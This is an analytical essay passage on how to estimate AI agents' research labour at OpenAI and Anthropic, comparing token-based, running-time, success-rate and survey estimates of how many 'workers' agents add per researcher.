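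With 4.8 million output tokens, the thought rate gives 20 workers instead of 250. The clock-based estimate is 3.1 workers, and the remaining difference arises because the model writes 6.5 times as fast as the assumed person thinks. Most of the original 80-fold gap came from counting all the billed tokens as output.

The task rate is harder to correct, because METR's token totals for GPT-5 probably include input. Comparing costs avoids this problem. In the reply to Ord, successful attempts cost about 3% as much as an engineer paid $120 an hour, or about $29 for an eight-hour day. At that rate, $600 pays for about 21 workers for a day, not counting the cost of failed attempts.

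For the recorded running time to match that figure, an agent would have to do almost seven hours of human work per hour of running. Agents can sometimes work at that rate. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the MirrorCode task in 14 hours, which works out to between 6 and 49 hours of human work per hour of running, but a day of research includes many hours that are much less productive.

### From August to October

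OpenAI published a second set of figures in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median researcher's daily usage in October was worth $2,400, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* found that the value of researchers' usage grew at a similar pace.

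Median spending had therefore quadrupled since mid-August, while average running time had risen only 1.8-fold. A forecaster who converts spending into workers would conclude that each researcher's AI workforce had grown more than twice as much as running time indicates. More expensive models, longer records to re-read and uncounted subagents could raise the cost per hour of running time. OpenAI may also have calculated its two running-time averages differently.

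A thought rate can give badly wrong results for the heaviest users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers' usage reached $23,000 a day. At $10 per million tokens and a thought rate of 380 words a minute, that equals about 9,600 workers for one researcher, almost as many people as all the leading labs employ. Nobody could direct that many workers or read what they wrote.

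### The human time of a request

Running time would be more useful if the log also recorded how long a person would have taken to do the same job. Johnston and colleagues had a language model estimate this from the text of users' requests, assuming an experienced worker without AI. They sampled a random 0.1% of individual customers who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, so the sample didn't include the company's own researchers.

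In December 2025, 2.1% of the sampled users made at least one request that the model judged to be eight or more hours of work. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who asked for at least an hour's work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. OpenAI calls these thresholds "directional rather than exact".

The shares count everyone who gave Codex at least one long task in a month, so they don't measure what fraction of the work was long or whether Codex finished it. Adding up the estimated times wouldn't solve this, because requests to correct Codex's mistakes would increase the total. If Codex botches an eight-hour task and the user sends four more requests to repair it, each estimated at an hour, the total is 12 hours for an eight-hour job.

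This kind of double counting could be common. Users were more than twice as likely to ask for over an hour's work in the first message of a conversation as in the fourth, and Johnston and colleagues suggest that later messages tend to be narrower refinements.

### Success and steering

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its own researchers' agents had succeeded at their tasks, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the previous six months, though, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which would inflate the success rates if those tasks failed more often than the rest.

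The November figures measure the rate of success without any intervention. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October that rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Better models may explain only part of the rise, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated and may have learned to choose more suitable ones.

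These success rates allow a rough check of whether an hour of agent running time equals an hour of human work. If 46% of attempts succeed, and failed attempts run as long as successful ones, agents must work at 2.2 times human speed to finish an hour of human work per hour of running. At a 35% success rate, they must work at 2.9 times human speed. Current models can often work that fast, so 3.1 workers per researcher may well be too low for tasks that agents can do alone.

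An hour of agent work adds the same amount to the log whatever the task, but success rates differ, so the right correction varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports a 79% success rate at checking training runs, but a 75% failure rate on complex code for running models.

An attempt that needs help is still useful, since a researcher may fix it with one sentence. But helping takes some of the researcher's time, which the log of agent hours leaves out. If a lab's agents ran twice as long because users kept sending them back to try again, the lab would report twice as many agent-workdays.

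People also still do most of the work that would make an agent a researcher-equivalent. OpenAI classified its agents' output tokens by type of research activity and found that high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown since, as had technical help. Staff still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

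### Changes in research output

If each researcher really had the help of several more, the organisation's output should have changed noticeably, and some of it has. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken down, but attendance fell so far during 2026 that one team ended them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also declined. In these cases, agents seem to have replaced hours that skilled people used to spend helping each other.

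Experiments are closer to research progress than support requests are, and the gain in experiments looks smaller, even though the number per experimenter reached a record in August. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), a LessWrong reader's commentary on the November charts, notes that researchers' use of coding tools had risen by about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Lines of code per contributor had also risen, enough to suggest an eightfold gain in productivity, though Grendel1209 doesn't take that figure at face value.

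The records don't show that research output grew in proportion to either tokens or running time. A shortage of chips could explain this even if the agents were excellent. Researchers might also be running better experiments, which a count of experiments would not reflect.

A survey in the November report gives an estimate that depends on neither the clock nor the thought rate. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40%. On a team of ten, the agents would replace four people, or two thirds of a worker for each of the six who remained. The corresponding figures are 5.7 from the clock for October and 1,000 from the thought rate, applied to $2,400 of tokens at $10 per million.

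People are poor judges of how much a tool helps them, and nobody in the survey had to make the trade. Still, their answers allow for failed attempts, time spent steering and unneeded work, all of which count as labour in the logs.

Anthropic's figures also suggest that AI contributes less than recorded agent hours imply. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The measure weights tasks by human working time and counts Claude as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under supervision. If people spent their whole day on the other 74%, Claude's share would add about a third of a workday for each day a person worked. The contribution could be larger, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead. Part of the measure relies on Claude's own ratings.

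Neither estimate accounts for the value of a single good idea. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped to produce key insights about the initial training of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Running time would understate the value of such an insight, which might take an agent minutes but be worth more than months of monitoring.
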